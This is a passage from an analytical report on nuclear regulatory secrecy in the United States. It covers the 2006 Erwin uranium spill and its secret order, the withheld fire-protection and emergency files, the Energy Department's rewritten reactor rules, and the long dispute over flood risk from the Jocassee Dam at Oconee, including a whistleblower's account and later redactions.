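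Only part of the transfer leaked, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the whole of it would have been more than enough for criticality in either place. If criticality had occurred, at least one worker would probably have received a dose large enough to cause acute illness or death. People outside the plant were in much less danger. William Travers, by then the NRC's regional administrator, told the commissioners that they might have received about 1 rem, compared with the 5 rem that the agency associates with off-site effects.

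The down-blending line stayed shut for about seven months. The company filled the pit with concrete.

A few officials outside the NRC knew about the spill. The agency sent its special inspection report, marked Official Use Only, to Tennessee's radiation office in June 2006, and its resident inspector talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the spill. The agency also reported the spill as a level 2 event on the international scale for nuclear incidents, without naming the plant.

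### Twenty days to contest a secret order

The NRC and the company settled the matter through a mediator in the autumn of 2006. On 21 February 2007 the agency issued the result as a confirmatory order, which makes a company's promises a binding part of its licence. The text, which the Federal Register (2007) eventually printed, covers much more than the spill. The other apparent violations were these:

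- a supervisor deliberately repaired equipment without the required respirator;
- an acting building manager deliberately moved liquid waste without approval;
- on four dates in 2005 and 2006 the plant did not properly secure or attend its nuclear material;
- two guards deliberately skipped a vehicle search;
- the plant fell short in a mock attack on 8 March 2006, two days after the spill.

The spill alone involved eight failures, including failure to notify the NRC within an hour. The company and the NRC agreed that earlier penalties had not stopped violations from recurring, and that a poor safety culture seemed to be part of the reason. The company promised to hire outsiders to assess that culture, to repeat the assessment about two years later, and to reform how it tracked equipment changes. In return, the NRC did not formally cite the violations or impose a fine. The agency's spokesman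 argued that lasting improvements mattered more than repeated fines, a reasonable view that residents might have disputed.

Part VI of the order allowed anyone it adversely affected, other than the company, to request a hearing within 20 days of its issue, by 13 March. But the order was marked Official Use Only, so residents of Erwin could not read it. The company could read it, but had already waived its own right to a hearing.

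In July the NRC published the order without redactions, saying that it did not identify current security issues. Its most sensitive passages described the failed mock attack and the skipped vehicle search. If those were safe to publish in July, it is hard to see why the agency had to hide the respirator violation and the offer of a hearing in February, when the most recent violation was already nine months old.

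### How the case became public

The NRC must tell Congress each year about "abnormal occurrences", events that matter for public health or safety. The spill was one of three in the 2006 fiscal year at plants and hospitals that the NRC itself regulated. According to Wald, the agency would not have named the factory to Congress without the efforts of Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners. Jaczko named the company in a memo that became part of the public record, and argued that an informed reader could identify it from other public documents. According to CBS News, the commissioners held a special vote to set aside the Official Use Only rule for the report.

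The report went to Congress in April 2007 and the Federal Register published a summary on 4 May. The earliest local coverage in *News re: March 2006 Highly Enriched Uranium Spill*, a list of press reports in the agency's files, is a television item from 8 May, fourteen months after the spill.

On 30 May the commissioners met the company in a closed session. According to the redacted transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Security Issues* (2007), Jeffrey Merrifield asked why the staff's slides, which mostly listed meetings and inspections, were secret. He had discussed the Navy's concerns by phone in 2004 but had never imagined that "the totality of our process" would disappear from view. Michael Weber, who ran the office for nuclear materials, said the staff had applied the policy so broadly that it covered nearly everything the agency had on both companies. The staff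 also copied whatever markings the company put on its papers, he said, and the company was following Energy Department guidance that the NRC had still not seen.

Jaczko then pointed out that the 2004 letter had specifically exempted down-blending, the process in which the spill occurred. Edward McGaffigan, who had not known this, said the NRC had licensed down-blending in the open, "and once it's licensed it goes into the dark". Nobody at the meeting argued that all the files on the spill should be secret. McGaffigan had earlier voted for the looser useful-to-an-adversary test and still wanted to withhold anything that would help a terrorist, but he considered that entirely separate from how the agency dealt with a near-accident.

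Weber's one defence was that there had been no large outcry from the community when the staff changed the policy in 2004. Regular readers of the library could have noticed that 1,740 documents had been removed, but they had no way to notice that an order was missing if it had never appeared there.

On 22 June the commissioners told the staff to re-examine the criteria for withholding. On 3 July the leaders of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Klein. They accepted that real security information should stay secret but complained that the NRC had withheld far more than that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007) announced the release of the order on 19 July, and its publication on 30 July started a new 20-day period.

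When Congress asked whether the NRC had known that the policy would effectively end the public's part in licensing at the two plants, Klein replied in August that the agency "did not explicitly address these issues" in 2004. The NRC had still announced a few major actions, such as the proposed renewal of the BWX Technologies licence in 2006, but most licence amendments and proposed enforcement actions at the two plants had stayed secret. Klein defended the policy's original aim because the plants handle more dangerous material than ordinary fuel factories, and he noted that some papers on down-blending could raise the same concerns.

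The commissioners overturned the policy on 31 August 2007. By then the agency was withholding about 1,900 documents written since the start of 2004, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007). The staff would black out sensitive details and release those that showed how the agency had overseen the plants, and expected to finish by May 2008. The announcement did not cover documents from before 2004, which presumably made up most of the 1,740 the staff had removed from the archive.

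According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007), the secret papers included 45 licence amendments. The NRC, which included other fuel plants, counted 60 licensing actions and six orders, and said people might get a chance to request hearings on some of them.

### What the missed hearing was worth

Six requests for a hearing came in after the order was published. One was from the Sierra Club's National Radiation Committee and a Tennessee group called We the People. Nuclear Fuel Services opposed that request in its *Licensee's Answer to Request for a Hearing* (2007). The NRC's staff also opposed it.

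The staff's argument in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Response to Hearing Request* (2007) suggests that the public had lost very little through secrecy. Under a 1983 court decision, *Bellotti v. NRC*, the commission may limit a hearing on an enforcement order to whether the order should stand. Someone who wants a stricter order therefore has no case, because even a weak order leaves them safer than no order. The staff concluded that the petitioners, who wanted stricter terms, had no standing. Living near the plant did not give them standing, because they had not claimed that the order itself would harm anyone.

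But in an earlier case that the staff quoted, the commission had explained why it offers hearings on such orders even though petitioners seldom get them. An order might remove a restriction or otherwise make a plant less safe, and the notice is a "safety valve" in case one does. The notice can serve this purpose only if people can read the order, because otherwise they have to rely on the agency's judgment that it is harmless.

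The argument also applies only to enforcement orders. People can challenge an ordinary licence amendment on its merits, and the staff's lawyer told the petitioners to do so, since the NRC issues a notice of opportunity for hearing "for each license amendment". But three weeks earlier Klein had told Congress that the agency had not made most of the two plants' amendments public, so the public lost more through the 45 amendments than through the order.

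The petitioners also complained that the secrecy had kept vital information from the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, which assessed the health risks around the plant in 2006 and called the site an "indeterminate public health hazard". The staff did not dispute the complaint and replied only that it was outside the scope of the case.

Openness returned slowly. At a public meeting in May 2009, Linda Modica, who chaired the Sierra Club committee, asked what the plant had learned when its criticality detectors lost power. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official later apologised for taking so long to reply. He had tried to get the company's letter on the subject redacted for release, but people disagreed about what it could reveal. He eventually found that an inspection report from May 2008 had closed the matter.

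### Fire-protection and emergency files

The Erwin policy covered two unusual factories, but power reactors had a milder version of the problem for longer. The 2004 guidance kept incoming fire protection papers and emergency plans out of public view until someone asked for them and the staff reviewed them. Lochbaum (2014) pointed out in *Senseless Deprivation* that people could not know what to request, because ADAMS searches do not show even the titles of papers coded as non-public.

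Lochbaum learned of the practice from an NRC manager only after he had briefed the commissioners on fire protection in June 2014. He filed FOIA requests for every operating plant, and on 3 October the NRC released hundreds of documents. He found nothing blacked out in them. The plant owners had not asked for secrecy either, although NRC rules let them do so when they submit a document.

Some of the withheld papers were requests to amend reactor licences. In June 2006 the owner of Oconee in South Carolina applied to change the fire-protection requirements in the plant's three licences. The NRC publicly approved the change in February 2008 but did not release the application until 2014. Browns Ferry in Alabama got a similar approval in April 2007, five months after its owner applied. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC had deprived people of their legal right to comment or intervene.

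How far that is true depends on whether the NRC announced the applications in the Federal Register, as it normally does with amendments. Lochbaum does not say whether it did. If so, neighbours could not read the proposal, but they knew that an owner wanted to change its fire protection and could have asked for the document. That would be a smaller failure than the one at Erwin. The request from Turkey Point in Florida was for an exemption from the rules, and exemptions do not ordinarily come with a hearing.

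The NRC had two reasons for the practice. A few of the papers probably were sensitive, since a fire analysis can reveal as much as a layout drawing, and reviewing only those that somebody wanted saved staff time. But the agency already expected in 2004 that most of the papers were not sensitive, and it kept the rule for ten years.

The NRC was slower to release emergency-planning papers. By mid-October 2014 it had released none of those Lochbaum had requested, and its FOIA office attributed the delay to their volume, which averaged more than 550 pages per reactor. Meanwhile, the owners of several closed reactors, including San Onofre in California, were asking to cut back their emergency planning.

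### How intervenors get to see secret papers

A person who knows about a case may still need secret papers to argue it. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted procedures for people who needed Safeguards Information or other withheld material to petition to join a hearing. It also proposed letting the commissioners review disputes over access during a case, so that nobody would have to wait until the end to appeal, or release a secret before an appeal.

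The procedure was in use by December 2009. That month the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attached to a hearing notice a timetable for handling requests for sensitive documents below the level of SGI. By the twentieth day, the staff had to tell the requester whether the request had shown a reasonable prospect of standing and a need for the information. The staff also had to notify any party the release might harm.

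Requesters seeking SGI must also meet the usual conditions for access. Those granted access read the documents under a protective order that forbids them to share the contents. It is difficult for requesters to explain why they need a document they have never seen, but they can do so if the notice describes the decision properly.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled twice on how far this kind of access must go. Both cases began when the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California applied to store spent fuel in dry casks there. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to consider a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused and relied on the 2002 position that Diaz had defended to Markey. It gave four reasons:

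- an attack was too remote from the ordinary consequences of granting a licence;
- nobody could calculate its probability;
- the law did not require a worst-case analysis;
- a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

In June 2006, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, the court rejected all four as grounds for a blanket refusal to analyse the effects of an attack. It questioned how the NRC could call an attack speculative while carrying out a top-to-bottom security review against the same threat. The judges accepted that security might limit what the agency published or discussed at a hearing, but held that the agency still had to do the analysis and that the public could contribute information without seeing the whole file. The court upheld the NRC on the group's separate claims under the Atomic Energy Act.

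The NRC's staff then studied an attack and concluded in 2007 that it would have no significant environmental effect. Mothers for Peace wanted to test that conclusion in a closed hearing, where its representatives could see the secret material behind it. The NRC refused, and in February 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled in the agency's favour. The court held that neither environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to hold a closed hearing on information exempt from disclosure under FOIA.

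Under the two rulings, the NRC must consider the possibility of an attack but need not let its critics check the secret part of its reasoning. The first ruling has limited reach. In 2009 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held that the NRC did not have to consider terrorism when it renewed the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor.

### Rules rewritten without a security claim

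In 2025 the Energy Department kept the public out of a nuclear decision without citing terrorism. President Trump had ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, aiming to have them running by 4 July 2026. The department may regulate its own reactors, and in a new pilot programme it extended this power to privately built ones, including some away from government laboratories. Its staff then rewrote the internal "orders" that set safety, security and environmental protection requirements.

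The department shared the new orders with the companies in the programme but did not publish them. Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen for NPR, the public radio network. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, published on 28 January, reported that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. It had condensed seven security directives, totalling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. The new orders no longer required operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, or to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. The old orders prohibited most radioactive discharges into sewers not owned by the federal government, but under the new ones such discharges "should be avoided".

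This was probably legal. Changes to federal regulations require public notice and a chance to comment, but the department may change its orders internally, and it had published them in a database by custom. In January the department also wanted to drop some worker-safety standards for the same programme's reactors, but it had to publish a proposal because those standards were in the Code of Federal Regulations.

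Some of the changes may be sensible. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that the rule on keeping doses low deserved another look because companies had often applied it too strictly. But she said she would have wanted the public to discuss the loosening, and asked why the department had to hide from everyone else what it could show to companies. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), Edwin Lyman called the episode a reason to preserve the NRC as an independent and open regulator. His organisation added that pilot reactors would still need NRC licences to sell power, but that the NRC had agreed to limit its review of designs the department had already authorised.

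The department said it had given companies early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up its reviews, but the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved", not draft. The department did not claim that the orders would help an attacker, and such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with their later publication. On 25 February it told NPR, which had filed a FOIA request, that the orders were now on a public website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). In the month between the two reports, two of the companies, Antares Nuclear and Radiant Industries, announced that they had completed their preliminary safety analyses with the department.

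## When a flood hazard is labelled security information

For years the NRC withheld papers about flood risk at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina on security grounds, whereas the Energy Department gave no security reason for withholding its new reactor orders. The engineers who wrote the Oconee papers were worried that a dam upstream might fail because of an earthquake, a storm or a construction flaw. The NRC withheld the papers because someone might also break the dam on purpose.

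### A dam eleven miles upstream

Duke Energy's three Oconee reactors stand beside Lake Keowee. Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot bank of rock completed in 1973, is eleven miles to the north and holds back about 1.4 billion cubic metres of water. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2022), a licensing board's ruling that recounts the long dispute, the Atomic Energy Commission did not consider a dam failure credible when it licensed the reactors in the early 1970s, so the plant's licence never required it to survive one.

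A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the core keeps decaying. If the pumps that circulate cooling water stop for long enough, the fuel melts. Other American plants have diesel generators to power the pumps in an emergency, but Oconee relies on the nearby Keowee hydroelectric dam (Lochbaum, *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?*, 2012). In the early 1980s Duke added a last line of defence, the standby shutdown facility, a building with its own diesel generator and cooling systems. Its entrance is only one foot higher than the rest of the site.

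According to HuffPost, Duke calculated in 1983 that water from a broken Jocassee Dam would rise 4.7 feet at the plant, and built a five-foot wall around the standby facility a year later. A 1992 study required by FERC, the dam regulator, predicted a flood that would disable the whole facility. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*, gave the expected depth as 12.5 to 16.8 feet.

In September 2008, Duke described to the NRC a worst case in which the dam collapses completely and without warning. Operators shut the reactors down within an hour. The water arrives after about five hours, overtops the wall and disables the standby facility. The cores are damaged eight to nine hours after the dam breaks, and the containment buildings fail after 59 to 68 hours, exposing the public to a significant dose of radiation. Duke argued that this was unrealistic because a real dam would fail more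 slowly and give operators more time.

### How likely the dam was to fail

The licensing board's ruling gives the first four of these estimates of the yearly chance of failure, and HuffPost gives the last two.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Duke and the Electric Power Research Institute | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1987 | Duke | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2007 | Duke | 1 in 71,000 |
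| 2007 | NRC staff | 1 in 5,500 |
| 2010 | NRC staff | 1 in 3,600 |
| 2012 | Duke | 1 in a million |

When a yearly chance is this small, multiplying it by the number of years gives a good estimate of the chance over the whole period. In 2012 Oconee had 22 years left on its licences. The NRC's 2010 figure of 2.8 in 10,000 per year therefore meant roughly a 1 in 163 chance that the dam would fail before the plant closed, while Duke's 2007 figure meant about 1 in 3,200.

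The estimates differ so much because the two sides used different methods. Duke calculated how often particular problems might occur, such as seepage, a slide in the embankment or a weak foundation. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought Duke's result did not fit the record of similar rock-fill dams, and used that record instead. The NRC lists the 2010 study as a "Generic Failure Rate Evaluation". A generic rate assumes that Jocassee is typical of its kind, which a well-built and closely inspected dam may not be. Duke's calculation left out earthquakes and water flowing over the top of the dam. NRC investigators later conceded that no single model of dam failure was generally accepted.

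Some of the critics' comparisons were careless too. HuffPost wrote that the dam was far more likely to fail within 22 years than a tsunami had been to cause the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. But its Fukushima figure, 1 in 1,000, was for a single year, and in any given year the tsunami was more than three times as likely as the dam failure.

Even so, the NRC's figure was alarming. Its staff expected all three cores to melt if a dam failure flooded the site, so the chance of a triple meltdown was close to the chance of a dam failure.

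### What the NRC knew before Fukushima

NRC inspectors noticed in early 1994 that the flood predicted in 1992 would overtop Duke's wall, although Duke had told the agency in 1990 that the standby facility would cope. They closed the issue that December, after Duke had removed from its safety analysis the claim that the facility could handle a rapid dam failure and had promised a new risk study. Duke submitted the study in 1995, estimating the chance of core damage from an earthquake that broke the dam at about 1 in 143,000 a year. The study was part of the programme on external hazards whose papers the NRC withdrew after September 2001.

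In August 2003 workers removed a cover from the flood wall to run a temporary power cable through it, and nobody closed the hole for two years. An inspector cited Duke for this in 2006, and Duke contested the finding until November 2007. While defending the citation, the inspector came across the old flood study by accident, which revived the issue. Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the NRC, described how this happened in an email that Vrahoretis (2012), a lawyer in the chairman's office, forwarded in *Guidance on Providing OUO to Congress*.

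According to Criscione, the NRC's inspection report of April 2006 was public and gave the flood height as 12 to 16 feet. The secrecy began in 2007, when the headquarters office for reactors joined the case and started stamping its correspondence "Official Use Only – Security-Related Information". In an August 2008 letter, the office asked Duke whether Oconee had adequate safeguards against a dam failure. Criscione noticed that the word "security" appeared in that letter only in the stamps.

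The NRC staff pressed Duke in private. In April 2009 they told the company that a dam failure was "a credible event" and that it had not shown that Oconee would be adequately protected. That month Melanie Galloway, deputy head of the office's risk division, filed a formal dissent because she thought the agency was taking the wrong approach. In June 2010 the NRC sent Duke a confirmatory action letter, which records a company's promises. Duke had to keep its temporary measures in place, calculate the largest flood a dam failure could cause, and list the permanent changes it would make. Criscione gave the deadline for adequate protection as 30 November 2011.

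In January 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff accepted Duke's calculation of the flood over the objection of Jeffrey Mitman, a senior risk analyst. Mitman argued in a dissent that Duke had assumed too low a water level in the reservoir. The commission also stamped his dissent Official Use Only. Six weeks after the staff's decision, a tsunami overtopped the sea wall at Fukushima and three reactors melted down.

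### Perkins's study and its redactions

Richard Perkins, another NRC risk engineer, was then leading a study of whether dam failures threatened other plants. He and his colleagues finished it in July 2011. It covered 32 reactors at 20 sites and concluded that floods from upstream dams posed "a larger than expected risk to plants and public safety". The NRC accepted this as grounds for a formal investigation, which it later made part of its response to Fukushima. On 6 March 2012 it published a heavily redacted copy of the study and announced that the study had not identified any immediate safety concerns.

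The redactions removed several kinds of information:

- the NRC's estimate of how often a dam like Jocassee fails;
- Duke's hour-by-hour account of the worst case;
- the distances between dams and plants;
- the NRC's 2009 statements that a failure was credible and that Duke had not shown adequate protection;
- the dates on which the NRC and Duke had corresponded about the problem.

Duke's account of the worst case is the hardest of these to judge. An attacker who read it would learn that destroying one dam could melt three reactors, and that the first damage would come within a working day. Duke had an accidental failure in mind, but the water would do the same thing after an attack. Criscione replied that anyone who had watched Fukushima could work this out for themselves. He was probably right about the outline, but the timing was new information.

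The distances were on any online map. The failure rate came from accidents and building flaws, so an attacker could not have used it to judge how hard the dam would be to blow up. The 2009 statements and the dates were of no obvious use to an attacker, but a resident of Oconee County would have learned from them that the regulator had doubted the plant's protection for three years. Criscione wrote that what the Union of Concerned Scientists needed "to evaluate our performance was redacted from the report".

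Criscione also wrote that the reactor office had wanted to cut Duke's timeline even from the version for the NRC's own reviewers. Michelle Bensi, one of the study's authors, at first told NRC investigators that nobody had asked for anything to be removed. She later clarified that staff had discussed whether some details were necessary and had settled on a public and a non-public version. On either account, the full study reached the reviewers.

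### The complaint, the leak and the inspector general

On 14 September 2012 Perkins complained to the NRC's inspector general that the staff had redacted the study to avoid embarrassment, as HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* reported. Criscione was not assigned to work on dams and had learned of the problem from colleagues. Four days later, Criscione sent a 19-page letter to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and copied congressional staff and the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers.

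In the covering email to *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, Criscione (2012) argued that safety and security problems need different solutions. A thicker wall protects a plant from a natural flood, while guards protect a dam from saboteurs. He thought that if the dam was a security weakness, the government should have protected it within months, quietly and separately from the safety debate, and that hiding basic facts about the reactors protected neither the plant nor the dam.

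By early October Greenpeace had the unredacted study. It gave the study to HuffPost, which put it online later that month. Criscione said he had given restricted documents only to congressional offices and the Office of Special Counsel. On 25 October the NRC's security chief told him that he had released restricted information outside the agency and must stop immediately.

The rules did not make clear whether Criscione had done anything wrong. NRC policy allowed only people with an "established need-to-know the information for conducting official business" to see such papers. He asked whether a Senate committee's staff met this test, or an intern in the local representative's office, and whether he had to consult the office that wrote a document before showing it to Congress. He had no answers when he wrote to his union the next day. That morning he had learned of a 1912 law that protects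 the right of federal employees to give Congress information, but in the afternoon his managers told him that anything for Congress had to go through them. Section 147 sets a clear rule about Congress for Safeguards Information, but the looser label had no such rule.

Criscione had asked the inspector general to investigate whether the agency was misusing its security stamps. According to Lochbaum's 2017 article, the inspector general investigated Criscione instead, and offered him a choice between resigning and being referred to the Justice Department. He refused to resign. The Justice Department declined to prosecute and marked "No Federal Offense Committed" on its form. Lochbaum was an ally of Criscione's, but the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the form through a FOIA request.

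### Exemption 7(F)

Until 2011 agencies could often withhold security material under FOIA's Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Lower courts had stretched these words to include internal records that might help someone break the law. Then Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at a local munitions depot would reach. In March 2011, in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, and that the exemption did not cover the maps. The justices recognised that the Navy had a serious interest in protecting the maps and said other exemptions, including 7(F), might cover them, but did not decide whether 7(F) applied.

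The NRC relied on Exemption 7(F) to withhold papers about Oconee. The exemption applies only if the agency compiled the record for law enforcement purposes and disclosure is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety.

Criscione appealed against a redaction in February 2013, arguing that the hazard came from nature and engineering, not terrorism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2013) answered that Congress had broadened the exemption in 1986 and that courts had allowed agencies to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if a dam broke. It released a little more of the document and withheld the rest. The following year the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the withholding of such maps along the Mexican border. The judges reasoned that a terrorist could use them to decide whether a dam was worth attacking.

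In December 2014 the agency rejected another of Criscione's appeals, this time over a diagram of the Jocassee Dam's design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) explained that the diagram was a law enforcement record because the staff had used it to study an issue "related to a licensee's compliance" with the agency's regulations. Courts read "law enforcement" to include civil regulation, but the NRC's reading covers nearly every technical paper it holds about a plant, since most of its work is checking compliance. The law enforcement condition therefore excludes almost nothing, and whether the agency can withhold a record then depends on how likely the disclosure is to endanger someone.

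On that second condition, the NRC has a good case for withholding the diagram, which might show an attacker where to strike, and a reasonable one for withholding flood maps. Its case for withholding a failure rate or the date of an old letter is much weaker, and no court in these precedents had considered anything similar.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which supports government whistleblowers and had brought the Mexican border case, sued the NRC for the Oconee papers. In September 2013 it announced in *Flood Risk to Reactors Underestimated and Unaddressed* that the NRC had released Perkins's study and Criscione's letter to Macfarlane but still withheld parts of other documents. HuffPost had put the study online eleven months earlier, so the lawsuit added little to what the public knew about it, although a leak does not oblige an agency to confirm that a document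 is genuine.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

The NRC said it had coordinated the "necessary redactions" in Perkins's study with the Department of Homeland Security, FERC and the Army Corps of Engineers. An NRC engineer who spoke to HuffPost anonymously said that Homeland Security had approved the release of the full text, and Lochbaum heard the same. PEER's *Lawsuit to Ventilate Reactor Inundation Nightmare Scenarios* stated that all three agencies had consented, and it offered copies of their permissions. Both accounts may be true, since the NRC could have consulted the other agencies, learned that they had no objection and made the redactions anyway. In its statement, the NRC did not say that any of them had asked for the redactions.

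The NRC took the threat to the dam seriously enough to discuss it with the security agencies, so embarrassment is unlikely to have been its only motive. Its *Web Package for FOIA/PA Cases 2012-0325* (2015) lists a briefing for Homeland Security on Oconee and Jocassee in November 2008. Criscione accepted that in 2007 the agency's 2004 guidance, which he had marked up line by line, favoured withholding the papers. He objected that the staff had meant this as a provisional judgement but, as far as he could find, had never tested it. He proposed that whenever the NRC withholds an important safety problem on staff judgement alone, it must begin a proper assessment of the threat. The agency could then have acted quickly without letting a guess made in 2007 settle the matter in 2012.

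Critics also charged that secrecy reduced the pressure on Duke. The deadlines did slip. Duke delivered its list of changes in April 2011, five months late and seven weeks after Fukushima, and asked for 30 months from NRC and FERC approval of its plans to build them. The NRC then merged the work into its slower national response to Fukushima, which by Criscione's estimate moved the completion date to 2017. On 20 September 2012 the NRC staff insisted on 2016.

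That letter went out six days after HuffPost's first article. Public argument continued for four more years but did not bring the date any further forward, and Duke finished in 2016 as planned. The public inspection report of 2006 had produced no outcry. These facts count against the idea that openness alone would have forced a quick repair.

Secrecy more clearly limited what outsiders could do. A petition asking the NRC to act against a plant needs specific facts, which the critics of Yankee Rowe had found in the owner's public reports. From 2008 to 2012, the equivalent facts about Oconee were in letters stamped as security information. Neighbours could have based a petition on the 2006 report, but they could not have cited the failure rate the NRC had estimated or its view that Duke had not shown adequate protection.

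Mitman, Bensi and Criscione told the investigators they thought the restrictions also hampered discussion inside the agency, though Bensi said they had not affected her own work. While writing his dissent in 2011, Mitman asked for a detailed flood analysis but did not receive it. He later heard that the staff had never had a copy.

### What Duke built, and the lower flood

Duke told the NRC in April 2016 that it had completed the five permanent changes. It had built or improved flood walls and moved some power lines and equipment to places less likely to flood, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016). The NRC inspected the work in May and closed the confirmatory action letter in June, six years after issuing it. Cathy Haney, the regional administrator, said the time was needed to get the best analyses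 and to learn from Fukushima, according to *Flood protection improvements at Oconee Nuclear*, a report by the local radio station WGOG.

The defences were designed for a smaller flood than the one the staff had accepted in January 2011. The staff had called that calculation the "new flooding basis" for the site. After Fukushima the NRC told every reactor owner to recalculate its flood hazards with current methods. It was willing to accept Duke's 2011 result, but the company chose to redo the work, and in March 2015 it submitted a revised analysis with a less severe flood. The staff wrote that both calculations followed the guidance and that the second removed some of the first's cautious assumptions. They also ruled out an earthquake or water flowing over the top as reasonable causes of dam failure, leaving a "sunny-day" failure, one caused by a hidden defect.

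Christopher Cook, who supervised the NRC's flood specialists, had always thought the 2011 calculation very conservative, and Bensi agreed that an earthquake was not a realistic cause. Mitman still believed that a storm could send water over the dam and erode it. Diane Curran, a lawyer for two environmental groups, told a licensing board that Duke had never met the 2011 evaluation and that the staff had never withdrawn it, according to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2021). The board rejected the groups' case in February 2022, without deciding who was right about the flood, because the groups had not justified an exception to rules that kept the issue out of licence renewals.

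### The Special Counsel's letter

In April 2016 the Office of Special Counsel asked the NRC to investigate Criscione's claim that the agency had failed to make Oconee and 18 other sites protect against dam failures. The law gives such investigations to the head of the accused agency, and the NRC's chairman assigned this one to three senior staff. They interviewed four people, including Criscione, and read hundreds of documents. On 30 June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) reported that the allegations were unsubstantiated, that it had required appropriate action at all 19 sites and that the remaining risk was very small.

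The investigators found weaknesses in Criscione's evidence. He had never worked on the reviews, was not a civil engineer, and had taken the list of 19 sites from Perkins's study without having specific concerns about them. He told the investigators that his main concern was to make the documents public. The chairman, Stephen Burns, concluded that Criscione might not disagree with the NRC about safety, and that the Special Counsel could not remedy his dissatisfaction with lawful FOIA decisions. The investigation therefore did not cover whether the secrecy had been wise.

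The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017) sent the findings to President Trump on 18 September 2017. It judged them reasonable, but wrote that Criscione and four experts who supported him had raised "serious concerns". It encouraged the NRC to use their expertise, particularly on the height of Oconee's flood barrier. Criscione had objected that the NRC never interviewed four of the employees he suggested.

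The subheading of the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's public notice, *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants*, reversed the NRC's finding. It stated that the NRC had found 19 plants "failed to protect against the risk of flooding", but the text below correctly reported that the agency had found the public adequately protected.

### Blacked out again

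In April 2024 the same two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, challenged a further 20-year renewal of Oconee's licences. Mitman, who had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote their expert report. According to *Notice of Appeal of LBP-25-01* (Curran, 2025), NRC staff took the filings off the public record to check them for sensitive information and later posted redacted versions. The groups also had to respond to a proposed protective order covering what a filing with the NRC called "unknown information", which the staff had yet to designate.

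In 2015 Congress exempted from FOIA any details of energy systems that FERC designates as critical infrastructure information, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) no longer had to argue that a flood study was a law enforcement record. The NRC has released a form for one set of proposed redactions, on which someone ticked "yes" to whether the information could help a person plan an attack and "no" to whether it was publicly available.

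The redactions also covered older documents. In August 2024 FERC approved the removal of flood heights from the transcript of the 2021 hearing and from the board's 2022 ruling, and the NRC's staff blacked out the units of measurement as well. In November the staff reviewed Criscione's 2012 email to Macfarlane. The current version includes the statement that a dam failure would melt all three reactors but not the number of hours it would take, which HuffPost had published in 2012. The email still shows the failure rate of 2.8 in 10,000, which the NRC had removed from Perkins's study as too sensitive.

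Beyond Nuclear and Sierra Club (2024) prepared a motion under the public acknowledgement doctrine, which generally stops an agency from withholding information it has already officially released. Criscione requested the unredacted texts in December (*FOIA Request for Oconee SLR documents*, 2024). The licensing board rejected the groups' case in January 2025, and they appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the three licences to 2053 and 2054, as its rules allow.

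## Independent review of secret information

The groups that challenged Oconee's licence renewal had to rely on documents that the NRC kept blacking out. One alternative is to give a few outsiders security clearances, let them read the secret papers, and have them report to everyone else. Congress tried this in late 2003, when it told the NRC to arrange a study of spent fuel storage by the National Academies, which Congress charters to advise the government on science.

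### The panel and its questions

Congress had heard contradictory accounts of the pools where reactor owners keep used fuel. According to Wald (2005), in *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes*, a group of independent scientists that included Frank von Hippel of Princeton had argued that an attacker could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". They wanted owners to move fuel more than five years old into dry casks, which are sealed containers of steel and concrete, and to spread out the younger fuel left in the pools. The NRC's staff and the industry answered that owners could pack pools densely and still keep them safe and secure. But the NRC's own analyses had suggested that such fires were possible, according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the published edition of the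 study. (The National Research Council ran studies for the Academies and has no connection with the NRC.)

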